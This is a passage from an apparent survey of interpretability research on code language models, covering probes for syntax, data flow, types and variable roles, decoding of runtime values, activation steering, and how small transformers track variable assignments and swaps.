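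The tokens determine the syntax tree, so a probe that did its own parsing could score well on any network. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado therefore also ran the probe on a network with random layers. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are small models trained on code and its documentation, while RoBERTa was trained only on natural language.

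| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |
| RoBERTa | 68.4 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |

The random network's low scores show that the probe alone can't account for most of the trained models' performance. But RoBERTa, which wasn't trained on code, covers more than 80% of the gap between the random network and GraphCodeBERT in each language, so training on code seems to add only six or seven points. Much of what the probe finds may be a general ability to group neighbouring symbols rather than knowledge of code.

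Other early studies also found small differences between models of code and models of prose. *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) reported a surprisingly slim margin. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) used 15 probing tasks on eight code models and found the text model BERT competitive on some of the tasks. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) tested models without training them on the task, and they did worse than a rule that always picks the token at a fixed distance. This is compatible with the probe's result, since hidden states can contain a structure that only a trained projection can extract.

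Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado also found that syntax trees were easiest to recover from the middle layers and that 64 to 128 dimensions were enough. Scores fell with more dimensions, which they attribute to the other information in the full vectors.

### Variable scope, data flow and correctness

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, went beyond syntax with eight tasks, nearly all on Java. They trained linear probes and compared each with the strongest simple baseline they could find, such as a classifier that only counts which words occur. The error rates below are for CodeT5, which was trained partly to predict variable names.

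| Task | Error |
|---|---|
| Find a token's place in the syntax tree | 1.3% |
| Tell whether a variable is declared where the code uses it | 1.4% |
| Spot a variable that someone has swapped for another | 4.6% |
| Identify the data-flow edge between two tokens, if any | 16.1% |
| Guess a variable's name from how the code uses it | 16.2% |
| Tell correct solutions to a problem from wrong ones | 22.8% |

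The second task involves a static property that takes more than matching names. In Java, a variable declared inside a pair of braces doesn't exist after the closing brace, so printing it there is an error even though the name appears just above. CodeT5's hidden states reflected this rule almost perfectly.

Data-flow edges were clearly harder to recover than syntax, though part of the difference may come from the probe, since a small neural network recovered them significantly better than a linear probe did. GraphCodeBERT did best on data flow, as expected, because its developers had trained it to predict such edges.

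The last task depends most directly on what a program does when it runs. Troshin and Chirkova collected 550 accepted and 384 rejected answers to one programming contest problem, which asks whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. The 22.8% error is well below the 41% from always answering "accepted", but the word-counting baseline came very close to it, and the models trained on code were no better than BERT. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that these models encode basic properties of code but lack a deeper understanding of its semantics. With 934 programs for a single problem, the experiment is too small to prove that, but it gives no sign that the models represented what the programs do.

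*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared syntax with three graphs that compilers and analysis tools use. The paper's example is a C function that subtracts 1 from `a`, prints a word, and returns `a + b` if `a` is greater than 10 and `b` otherwise. In a data dependency graph, `return a + b` depends on the subtraction, because the subtraction sets `a`. In a control dependency graph, `return a + b` depends on the condition. A control-flow graph has an arrow from each statement to any statement that can run directly after it, such as from the subtraction to the print statement.

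Ma and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether two pieces of code are linked, and scored it with Matthews correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the older code models, links in the syntax tree scored above 0.7. CodeBERT scored over 0.6 on control and data dependencies, although its training included no data-flow information. Control flow scored lowest. Larger models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, did not do much better. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger models have learned these structures but store them in a less accessible form, though the scores can't confirm this.

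They describe the control-flow graph as an approximation of the execution trace, and take the low score as a sign that models handle execution poorly. But the graph only shows which statements can follow which. The C function returns `b` when `a` is 5 and 19 + `b` when `a` is 20, but its graph is the same in both cases. A perfect score would have meant that the models encode the possible paths through a program, not that they encode which one a given run takes.

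In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) swapped operands, reordered branches or renamed variables in fragments of code, and found that code models could still fill in missing code. They concluded that the models learn a robust representation of what code computes, beyond its surface form. The result is evidence that models have learned something about what operators mean, for example that `a > b` and `b < a` are the same test. Applying that rule doesn't require knowing the value of `a` or `b`.

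### Steering a model's type predictions

Probes for syntax and data flow don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. Type prediction is a convenient way to test this, because the answer is often a single token. Python and TypeScript let programmers write types for only some variables, and a model can fill in the missing ones. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) studied this with two StarCoderBase models, of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

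The researchers started from real files in which the model predicted a type correctly. They then renamed variables, renamed types or removed other type annotations, without changing the code's meaning, until the prediction was wrong. In one file, the correct type was `dict`, Python's table of keys and values. After they renamed the variable `config` to `__tmp0`, the smaller model predicted `Repository`, a made-up type.

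To repair such errors, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for each original program and its edited version, and averaged the differences:

```
v = average of [ h(original prompt) − h(edited prompt) ]
```

There is one such vector for each layer. They then added the vectors to the hidden states of five middle layers while the model read other edited programs, from files not used in the average. This is called activation steering. The model got all of these programs wrong without steering, so any correct answer is a gain. The table shows the share of Python programs it got right with these vectors and, for comparison, with randomly chosen ones.

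| Edit | 1B, steered | 1B, random | 7B, steered | 7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| All three edits | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

Vectors computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors caused by renamed types, and vectors from Python corrected 77% of those in TypeScript. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a general mechanism for inferring types. They think the edits stop the model from recognising that the task is to predict a type, but don't damage the mechanism itself.

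The same steering vector is added to every program, so when it restores `dict` in one file and `float` in another, the information that distinguishes the two must come from the model's own processing of the code. This is an advantage over a probe, which might have learned to infer types from its training labels.

It is less clear what the vector does. Renaming types fills a program with unfamiliar names, and the model may wrongly predict one of them. A vector that only made such names less likely would also restore the right answer, and would work equally well in both languages. The results for renamed variables are also evidence against a general mechanism. Renaming a variable such as `config` removes the hint in its name, so the model has to infer the type from how the code uses the variable. Steering barely beat random vectors on this edit, and in TypeScript the smaller model's figures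 were 29% with steering and 26% with random vectors. The models seem to have often depended on the name.

The experiment also can't show how often that happens, because Lucchetti and Guha kept only programs where the edits eventually caused the model to make an error.

### Eleven roles that variables play

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* studies variable roles, which are closer to program behaviour. Its labels come from the computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi, who in 2002 described how programmers typically use variables.

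| Role | What the variable does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value | `limit = 10` |
| Stepper | moves through predictable values | `i` in `for i in range(5)` |
| Walker | moves through a data structure | `n` in `for n in nums` |
| Follower | trails another changing variable | `prev = node`, then `node = node.next` |
| Gatherer | accumulates successive values | `total = total + n` |
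| Most-wanted holder | keeps the best value so far | `if n > best: best = n` |
| Most-recent holder | keeps the latest value | `line = f.readline()` in a loop |
| One-way flag | switches between two values at most once | `found = True` in a loop |
| Container | gains or loses elements | `items.append(n)` |
| Organizer | only reorders its elements | `items.sort()` |
| Temporary | holds a value briefly | `tmp = a` in a swap |

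In the summing function, `nums` is a fixed value, `n` a walker and `total` a gatherer. A role describes how a variable changes over a run, but the researchers identified every role with static rules. The rule for a most-wanted holder, for example, matches a comparison between a candidate and the current value, followed by a replacement that depends on the result. They applied the rules to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, which contain about 3.5 million variables. About half received a role, and three quarters of the labels were fixed values.

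The labels are imperfect. When a person classified 660 selected variables, 85.5% of the roles assigned by the rules matched the person's, but the rules found only 67.8% of the roles the person identified. The probes therefore learn to predict the rules' output, which for some roles only approximates Sajaniemi's definition.

#### Names, text and edits

The researchers tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They paired each variable that had a given role with a similar variable in the same language that lacked that role. Current models process code from left to right, so the hidden state at the first `total` in `total = total + n` can't depend on what the line assigns. The researchers therefore added another mention of the variable after the line, as in `print(total)`, and trained linear probes on the hidden state there.

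Averaged over roles and layers, the probes had an AUC of 0.906 to 0.913, depending on the model. They beat two classifiers without access to the model, one given the letters of the variable's name and the other given the code up to the inserted mention. The margin was small for some roles. For most-wanted holders, the probes had an average precision of 0.95 and the classifier given the code had 0.90, with chance at 0.50. That role appears in the text as a comparison followed by an assignment, which is a fairly obvious pattern.

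Giving the variables in 1,100 pairs neutral names lowered the probes' AUC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUC of the classifier on names fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance. So the probes don't rely much on the variable's own name, although they could still have used the other names and the comments, which remained.

A harder test keeps the variable's name and changes its behaviour. If the fourth line of the summing function becomes `total = n`, then `total` is a most-recent holder, and the function returns the last item instead of the sum. The test used 1,698 pairs like this, and language models checked that each edit removed the role. The probe scored the original higher than the edited version in 81.3% to 87.7% of pairs. The classifier on names scored exactly 50%, since the names were identical, and the classifier on the code scored 75.0%.

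These figures show that the edit changes the probes' scores, but not that the probes detect the new behaviour. With cut-offs fixed beforehand, the probes still classed 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the old role. In the example, the probe would have given `total` a lower gatherer score but would usually still have classed it as a gatherer. The function still starts `total` at zero, loops over a list and returns the result, and this pattern probably accounts for much of the score. StarCoder made a similar mistake on Hooda and colleagues' triangle program when it kept adding the left number after they had reversed the condition.

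The models did less well when asked directly. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the best of twelve models, Gemma 3 27B, was 72.1% accurate at judging whether a variable had a given role, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### Steering roles

The researchers also tried to make models write programs in which variables play particular roles. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands, and selected the features that best predicted each role. They then added or removed the direction of such a feature while the model solved short Python problems.

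Removing features made the variable role disappear in 131 of 187 cases in Gemma 3 12B, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. The role disappeared in 72 of 109 cases in Gemma 3 4B, with 4 programs passing, and in 41 of 91 cases in Gemma 2 2B, with 2 passing. Removing random features led to nearly as many role changes with passing tests, and the difference was within the margin of error. Adding a feature rarely produced the role. Among steering strengths that kept programs correct, the best was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

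One steered model turned an empty stub into a working search for the most frequent item, but the researchers picked this example by hand. In another case, steering broke a correct program by replacing a substring check with an equality check.

Some of this failure has little to do with roles. The smaller models were weak even without steering, with Gemma 3 4B passing only 14 of 121 problems. The goal is also awkward, because many problems need the role being removed. A program that adds up a list needs a gatherer unless it uses an alternative such as Python's built-in `sum`, so removing the gatherer without supplying an alternative will usually break the program. Steering types was easier, since the model only had to complete one annotation in existing code.

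### Identical analysis, different output

If `total = total + n` becomes `total = n - total`, the function returns 4 for `[3, 5, 6]` instead of 14. The syntax tree keeps its shape, with subtraction in place of addition and the two operands swapped. The data-flow edges are the same, because `total` still depends on its old value and on `n`. The types don't change either. The rules for roles require a gatherer to build on its previous value, so `total` should still count as one. A model could encode all of this accurately for both versions without encoding that their outputs differ.

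Static properties are relevant to execution. To work out the value of `total`, a model has to identify the earlier line that the value comes from, and a data-flow edge gives that information. A type is also a coarse fact about the program state, much like the signs in abstract interpretation. But `total` is a whole number at every step of the run, so finding its type inside a model can't show whether the model follows changes in the state. Jin and Rinard's probes also looked for coarse features, but the robot's direction depends on the starting grid and changes with each turn.

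These results fit the recognition view. The role probes suggest that models encode roughly what a reader needs to recognise a summing loop. Models that encode syntax trees, data-flow edges, types and variable roles are better equipped for code analysis tasks such as finding bugs, completing code and translating between languages.

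## Are runtime values present when a model reads code?

Researchers who look for a runtime value in a hidden state first have to run the program and record the value. Large pretrained models are harder to study because they have seen many summing loops in public code, some with the result written beside them, whereas Jin and Rinard knew every program their Karel model had read.

Chen and colleagues avoided familiar programs by generating their own. They built a set of 24,300 short Python programs with random names, ran each one to check its answer, and kept only answers that are a single digit. Every program ends with a comment that asks for the value of one variable, so the model's next token should be the answer. The programs form six families of 4,050. In two of these families, the same computation appears once as a loop and once unrolled, as in this pair:

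```python
def run(n, x, y):
    for i in range(n):
        x, y = y, x + 1
    return x

out = run(3, 2, 5)
# The value of out is "
```

```python
def run():
    x = 2
    y = 5
    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    return x

out = run()
# The value of out is "
```

Both versions start with `x` at 2 and `y` at 5 and pass through the states (5, 3), (3, 6) and (6, 4), so the answer is 6. The other four families pass a value along unchanged, do two to four steps of arithmetic, choose a branch of an `if` statement, or compute something across nested function calls. The main model is the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Fifteen others are Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

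The researchers read the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the model holds (5, 3) while it reads the second update.

### Two ways to read the same hidden state

One way to test whether a runtime value is present is to train a linear probe on the model's hidden states, separately for each model, family and layer, using programs outside the test set. The probe assigns each hidden state to one of the ten digits or to an eleventh class, "no single digit". The researchers trained the extra class on programs of the same kind whose answers have several digits. Without it, the probe would have to pick a digit even when the hidden state contains nothing useful, and would sometimes be right by luck.

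The other method transplants the hidden state into a prompt that contains only the closing question, so the model's later layers have to decode the state. After a transplant at layer 12, for example, layers 13 to 28 must produce the digit. Even without a transplant, the short prompt makes the most likely digit about fifteen times as probable as the least likely one, so the researchers subtract these baseline scores.

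Transplanting a hidden state into a prompt that did not produce it could disturb the later layers for reasons unrelated to the answer. To check for this, Chen and colleagues kept the full prompt and blocked the question from drawing on the code after a chosen layer. Accuracy rose across the layers in almost the same way as with the transplant (correlation 0.978), so the transplant seems to measure what the later layers can do without the code.

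### How early the answer becomes decodable

In 74.2% of programs, the probe gave the right digit at the same layer as the transplant or an earlier one. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the first layer where the probe and the transplant were both right came an average of 10.7 layers after the first layer where the probe was right. Across all sixteen models, the probe was first right, on average, after 10% to 19% of the layers, depending on the family, and both were first right together after 42% to 52%.

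The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers define it. The gap ends only when both the probe and the transplant are right, so it can't be negative, and programs where the transplant was right first don't lower the average as they would in a plain subtraction. The starting point is also easy to reach, because the probe only has to be right at one layer. In the first 15% of layers, the probes' average accuracy ranged from 20% to 72% across models and families. A probe with an independent 20% chance of being right at each layer would be right at least once in the first five layers for about two-thirds of programs.

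Luck seems to have played a part in the loop family. The probe was first right after about 12% of the layers, the third or fourth of 28, and a network is unlikely to have finished up to four dependent updates by then. Chen and colleagues reran the analysis, counting a readout as right only if it was right for two or three layers in a row, and the average gap stayed at around ten layers. A lucky guess at one layer is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap. The probe could still have learned which digits are common in a family, because the answers were not evenly spread over the ten digits.

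A fairer comparison uses a single layer. At its best layer, the probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right for 72.2% of the function-call programs and 95.7% of those that pass a value along. By the study's counts, the model answered only about 30% and 77% of these correctly. The probe may have computed much of the answer itself, since it trained on many programs of the same family while the model had to answer without an example. But a linear probe can do little arithmetic across nested calls, so the hidden state probably already reflected some of the computation.

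### Four outcomes

The researchers sort the programs by what the two readouts show and whether the model's answer is correct:

- Resolved: both readouts are right at some layer, and the model answers correctly.
- Overprocessed: both readouts are right at some layer, but the model answers wrongly.
- Misresolved: the readouts are never right at the same layer, and transplants from the last quarter of the layers settle on a wrong digit.
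- Unresolved: the readouts are never right at the same layer, and the late transplants don't settle on any digit.

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It leaves out the few programs, between 0.1% and 5.9% of each family, for which the probe was wrong at every layer.

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
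| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loop | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

Of the 24,300 programs, about 40% were resolved and 26% overprocessed. The model answered about 46% correctly, including some programs where the two readouts never agreed on the right digit.

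As the programs get harder, the failures differ by program family. When the arithmetic programs went from two steps to four, the resolved share fell from 42.6% to 12.6% and the overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When function calls went from one level of nesting to three, the resolved share fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, and most of the difference went to the unresolved group. A model that works through the calls one after another and runs out of layers would produce the second pattern. We would expect a smaller drop from a model that only recognised the kind of program, although the rarity of deeper nesting in real code could also contribute to the drop.

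The name "overprocessed" implies that later layers spoil an answer that was already there, and there is direct evidence of this for some of the programs. Of the 112 overprocessed programs that Chen and colleagues started from, the model answered 84 with a wrong digit and 28 with something other than a digit. For the 84, they followed the scores of the right and wrong digits through the layers, and in 65 the wrong digit permanently overtook the right one in the last six layers. Some of the 28 other failures may be about the form of the answer, because the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, which is an odd way to ask for a number.

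The researchers also tried to repair the overprocessed cases by mixing 30% of the earlier, correct state into the hidden state two layers further on. This corrected 48% of them on average, but it also made 23% of the model's correct answers wrong. For arithmetic programs, it corrected about 40% of the wrong answers and made 40% of the right ones wrong, so it can't count as restoring a lost answer there. For programs that pass a value along, it corrected 67% and made 4% wrong, which is much better evidence that it restored a lost answer.

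### Loops and unrolled loops

By the study's counts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered about 42% of the loops and 34% of their unrolled versions correctly. Every program in the study contains a loop, so the drop can't come from counting programs that have nothing to unroll. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's larger figures may have that flaw.

The probe first succeeded at about the same depth on the loop and unrolled versions, but the unrolled programs more often failed to reach a layer where the transplant also worked. This gap was largest in programs that update two variables together, like the pair above. Across 107 such pairs, the hidden states favoured the right answer about equally in both versions through layer 21, and more strongly in the loop version from layer 22.

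To find the cause, the researchers copied MLP outputs (what each layer computes on each vector separately, unlike attention) from the loop run into the unrolled run. Doing this at layers 25 and 26 closed 82.6% of the difference between the runs in the right answer's score, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying from an unrelated program corrected none, but still closed 29.5% of the difference. They tested this only in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

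A model that relies on recognising patterns should do better on the loop, because `for` and `range` mark a familiar pattern, while three identical assignments in a row are rare in real code. That seems the natural reading, but the two versions also differ in where the starting values appear. In the study's example, the loop version gives them in the second-to-last line, close to the question, while the unrolled version gives them at the top of the function. A model that tracks state might do worse on the unrolled version just because it has to retrieve the values from further back.

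Chen and colleagues tested real functions only by measuring how often models predicted the right output. They did not apply their readouts, because these functions' outputs are usually longer than one token. On 200 of CRUXEval's 800 functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 54.0%, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 50.5% and Llama 2 7B 17.5%, roughly the same order as on the generated programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scored 1.0%, mainly because it copied the prompt's `??` placeholder instead of replacing it. All of these models are far weaker than the best current ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro, whose hidden states outside researchers can't inspect.

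### Values that the prompt already contains

A probe can pick up values from a program's text without any execution. One of Chen and colleagues' branch programs returns 7 if a number is at least 42 and 3 otherwise. A probe that finds the two `return` lines and guesses between their digits is right half the time. Compared with a chance rate of one in ten, that looks like evidence that the model represents the program's result.

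Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, compare probes against a baseline that assumes a probe can detect which values are in the prompt but not which one is correct. Their test uses lists, not code. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens, and asks for the action word paired with one of the nouns. There are 25 possible action words, so a blind guess is right 4% of the time, while a guess among the eight in the prompt is right 12.5% of the time. The researchers use the higher figure, which they call the present-set baseline. In general, it is 1/K for K values in the prompt.

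One test applied the probe to cases that a model gets wrong, where any success must come from the probe itself. Across 14 models, the probe beat the 12.5% chance rate by an average of 19.6 points. Another test kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that only detected which words were present, or which came last, would give the same answer every time and score 12.5%. The actual probes' answers changed with the question, and they beat that rate by 37 points.

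So a pairing stated in the prompt can be decodable even when the model answers wrongly. But later lines in a program can replace earlier values, and when a later instruction overwrote a noun's action word, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors fell to near the baseline. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt did not help. Accuracy also fell to near the baseline when a pairing held only inside a stated region of the text, much like a local variable.

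#### The two baselines on executed Python

Ravulapalli and Chadha then turned to real code in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They ran reference solutions from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems, recorded the final value of a variable, and trained probes to predict it from the hidden states of four code models. The loose baseline, a guess among ten possible values, has a chance accuracy of 0.10. The strict baseline is about 0.31, which corresponds to roughly three candidate values in each prompt.

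The probes scored about 28% to 37%, which is 2.8 to 3.7 times the loose baseline but only 0.9 to 1.2 times the strict one, a guess among the values in view. For all four models, the difference from the strict baseline was within the margin of error. The probes favoured the value that Python computed over the most recent one in the text, by 0.25 to 0.12, so they were not simply picking the last number.

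This is one small preprint, with four models in this test, and part of its data and code is not yet public. The models answered 70% to 75% of these questions correctly, and a probe on the hidden state that produces the answer should do about as well. The probe scores of 28% to 37% therefore make sense mainly for the questions the models got wrong, which is how the preprint introduces these tests. The result suggests that when a model gives the wrong value, its hidden state usually does not contain the right one. It is not evidence that models lack runtime values when they answer correctly.

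The strict baseline can also be too strict, because it assumes that the right value appears in the prompt. In the loop example above, the answer 6 does not appear in the text, so guessing among the visible values never gives the right answer. A probe that found the 6 even 20% of the time would do better than such guessing could. The baseline is fair for `return 7` and `return 3`, but not for a value that only execution produces.

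Ravulapalli and Chadha also report a positive result, on programs where a model has to follow a variable to a value that does not appear in the prompt. In cases the models got wrong, probes on six models recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the strict baseline. The preprint describes these programs only briefly, and it is unclear what that baseline, the chance of naming a value in the prompt, should mean when the correct value isn't there. Even so, the result conflicts with the executed-code result and is the better evidence that hidden states can contain computed values.

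The researchers also tested the models on CRUXEval, following a plan fixed in advance. Each model made only 7 to 12 errors, and the plan required 40, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none. The probes recovered a function's input, which appears in the prompt, at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, but its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. This is consistent with the suspicion that much of what probes find in code is copied from the text.

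#### Decodable but unused, or merely outvoted?

When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives the wrong one, it is tempting to conclude that the model had the information and failed to use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why this doesn't follow. Let Z be the right answer, R the last hidden state, S the scores that the model computes for the candidate answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. The model computes S from R, and S determines Ẑ, so the uncertainty H about the right answer can only stay the same or grow from R to S to Ẑ:

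```
H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)
```

Comparing a probe with the model's answer doesn't show where information is lost, because all the loss may happen in the last step, when the model picks the highest score. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and it gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always answers 0, even though the right answer can be determined from its score for 1. A probe would then be right on all of the model's errors without having found anything that the output scores lacked.

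Their evidence on tracked variables looks like this case. The probe did no better than the model's own scores on any of the six models, and in 29% to 41% of cases the value it recovered was the model's second choice. They also tested this directly on the list task with the small model Pythia-1.4B, training one decoder on the last hidden state and another on the scores. When the fully trained model made an error, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. With six candidates, both are close to chance, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.

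The same caution applies to the gap that Chen and colleagues measured. When the probe succeeds but the transplant fails, the hidden state may contain only a weak preference for the right digit, which a trained classifier can detect and the model's later layers would strengthen if the code were in context.

### Other attempts to decode execution

Few studies have tried to decode runtime values from pretrained models, and fewer have used the strict baseline. In *CodeRL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear regression to predict variables' values from the hidden states at the variables' own tokens, in code the model had written for HumanEval problems. This is closer to a probe for the intermediate 8 than anything in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

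One experiment compared the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with two versions that had extra training. The first was rewarded for writing programs that passed tests, and the second also practised working out the final values of variables in its own failed programs. Probes that predicted runtime values from the models' hidden states had the lowest error on the second version at every layer, most clearly in the middle ones. The practice evidently made the values easier to predict from the hidden states, but comparing the models with each other doesn't show how much of the prediction depends on information beyond the program text. A variable in a function has no value until the function receives an input, and if that input isn't in the prompt, a probe can only learn typical values, such as small numbers for a counter. A comparison with a probe given just the text would show how much of the prediction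 goes beyond that.

Other recent probes of code models, including those in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, predict properties of programs rather than runtime values, so they don't need a baseline for values that appear in the prompt.

The closest evidence about the line currently executing comes from asking models in words. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, without special training, on predicting a Python program's state after its next step. It named the right next line 53.8% of the time. The researchers take this as a decent understanding of control flow, but in most code the next line to run is the next line of text, so always choosing that line would also be right quite often. When they asked about a point one to ten lines ahead, accuracy fell to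 16.8%. Such answers show what a model can report, and its hidden states could contain more.

Ravulapalli and Chadha say a decisive test would need values that don't appear in the prompt, enough errors to measure, and a comparison with the model's own output scores. Many of Chen and colleagues' programs may already meet the first condition. Rescoring their probes on only the programs whose answer digit isn't in the text would show how much of the early decodability comes from copying. Researchers could look for the program state itself by probing the unrolled version of the example at the end of each update and checking for 5 and 3, then 3 and 6, before the model reaches the question.

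## How trained transformers follow variable assignments and state changes

Interventions on code models processing real Python haven't settled whether the models use the values that probes find in them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, putting the decoded value back into a code model corrected more wrong answers than inserting a wrong value did (0.49 against 0.33 in the clearest case), but the wrong value also corrected some answers in every model. Researchers have made more progress with transformers trained on one small task, where they can change a single fact in the input and follow its effect through the layers.

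### A chain of assignments and a shortcut

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer from random parameters on programs like this one:

```
a = 3
b = a
c = b
d = 7
#c:
```

Each line gives a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and the last line is a question about the value of one variable. To answer 3, the model has to follow a chain of three steps, from `c` to `b`, from `b` to `a` and from `a` to 3. The line `d = 7` is a distractor. The actual programs in the task have 16 assignments before the question and chains of one to four steps. They also contain distractor chains, some of which branch off from the relevant chain, so the model can't just pick the digit at the start of the longest chain.

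The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. By the end of training it answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly. It did about as well when the researchers withheld a tenth of the variable-digit combinations from its training data.

For the first 800 training steps or so, the model learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned a shortcut of answering with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This gave the right answer for over 90% of the programs whose answer was on line 1. The shortcut worked so often because the program generator was more likely to extend long chains of assignments, which tend to begin early. Some time after step 14,000, accuracy jumped to 99%, and the model could now follow chains wherever they began. Six training runs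 with different random seeds all went through the same three phases.

To find out how the fully trained model gets its answers, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differ only in the digit at the start of the relevant assignment chain, such as `a = 3` and `a = 5`. They copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from the second run into the first and checked whether the model then answered 5.

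In the program above, the 3 is on line 1. For most programs like this, the value went straight to the colon at the end of the question within the first layers, without passing through `b = a` or `c = b`. Copying the colon's hidden state at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of cases, even at the end of training. So the model kept its first-line shortcut after it had learned to follow chains, although the second-line shortcut disappeared.

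The surviving shortcut also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, so the trained model could well get the five-line example wrong. When the answer was further down, the model handled programs of a wide range of lengths, up to 25 lines. Wu and colleagues say the general mechanism overrides the shortcut when necessary, but that description doesn't explain how the network detects when it is necessary.

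### How the value travels

Moving the distractor to the top and adding a second one puts the 3 on a later line:

```
d = 7
e = d
a = 3
b = a
c = b
#c:
```

The value moves along the chain of assignments. In programs like this one, the answer depends on the hidden state at the `3` up to about layer 6, at the `a` of `b = a` around layers 7 and 8, at the `b` of `c = b` around layers 8 and 9, and at the `c` in the question at layer 10. Wu and colleagues also identified the attention heads that move the value. Heads are the parallel parts of a layer's attention, and each can draw on different earlier tokens. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 handle the first step, three heads in layers 7 to 9 handle the second and third, and three heads in the last layer pass the result to the position where the model predicts the answer.

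They then copied only part of a hidden state. From its 512 dimensions, they picked 10 directions that best predicted the digit and 26 that best predicted the name of the variable on the left of the line. Swapping only the digit directions changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08%. These results are good causal evidence, and they suggest that the last token of `b = a` holds something like a record that `b` is 3, with the name and the value stored separately. When a later line mentions `b`, the model can find the record by its name and copy the value.

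The heads that Wu and colleagues identified can't be the whole explanation, because they cover three steps in four layers. The model remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer wasn't on the first two lines, although it had trained on chains of at most four steps. In four-step chains, the interventions could not trace the value past the second assignment.

The transformer Wu and colleagues studied processes tokens from left to right, so its hidden states on earlier lines can't depend on which variable the last line queries. If the hidden state at the `a` of `b = a` contains a 3 when the last line queries `c`, it also contains a 3 when the last line queries `d`. Their conclusion that the model follows only the assignments that matter therefore can't be quite right for the lines before the query. The model presumably resolves the distractor lines as well.

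This may help explain why the probes in the same study seldom recovered the complete program state. Each line seems to hold the value of its own variable, so the state is spread over many tokens. A probe that reads one hidden state at the end of one line would miss most of it.

### Updates that have to stay in order

In the example programs that Wu and colleagues print, no variable ever receives a second value. A reader can follow the names back to a digit without caring when each line runs. Swaps are different:

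```python
x, y, z = 1, 2, 3
x, y = y, x
y, z = z, y
x, y = y, x
y, z = z, y
print(x, y, z)
```

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied this problem without code. Each input token stands for one reordering of three or five objects, and the model has to give the order of the objects after every token in sequences of 100 tokens. The paper uses reorderings because many other tracking problems can be translated into reorderings of five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also puts variables that take each other's values at the top of its four levels of difficulty, above updates such as `x = x + 5`. Scores for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models it tested fell to nearly zero on its hardest problems.

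The obvious way to run the program is one line at a time:

| After | `x` | `y` | `z` |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| first swap | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| second swap | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| third swap | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| fourth swap | 3 | 1 | 2 |

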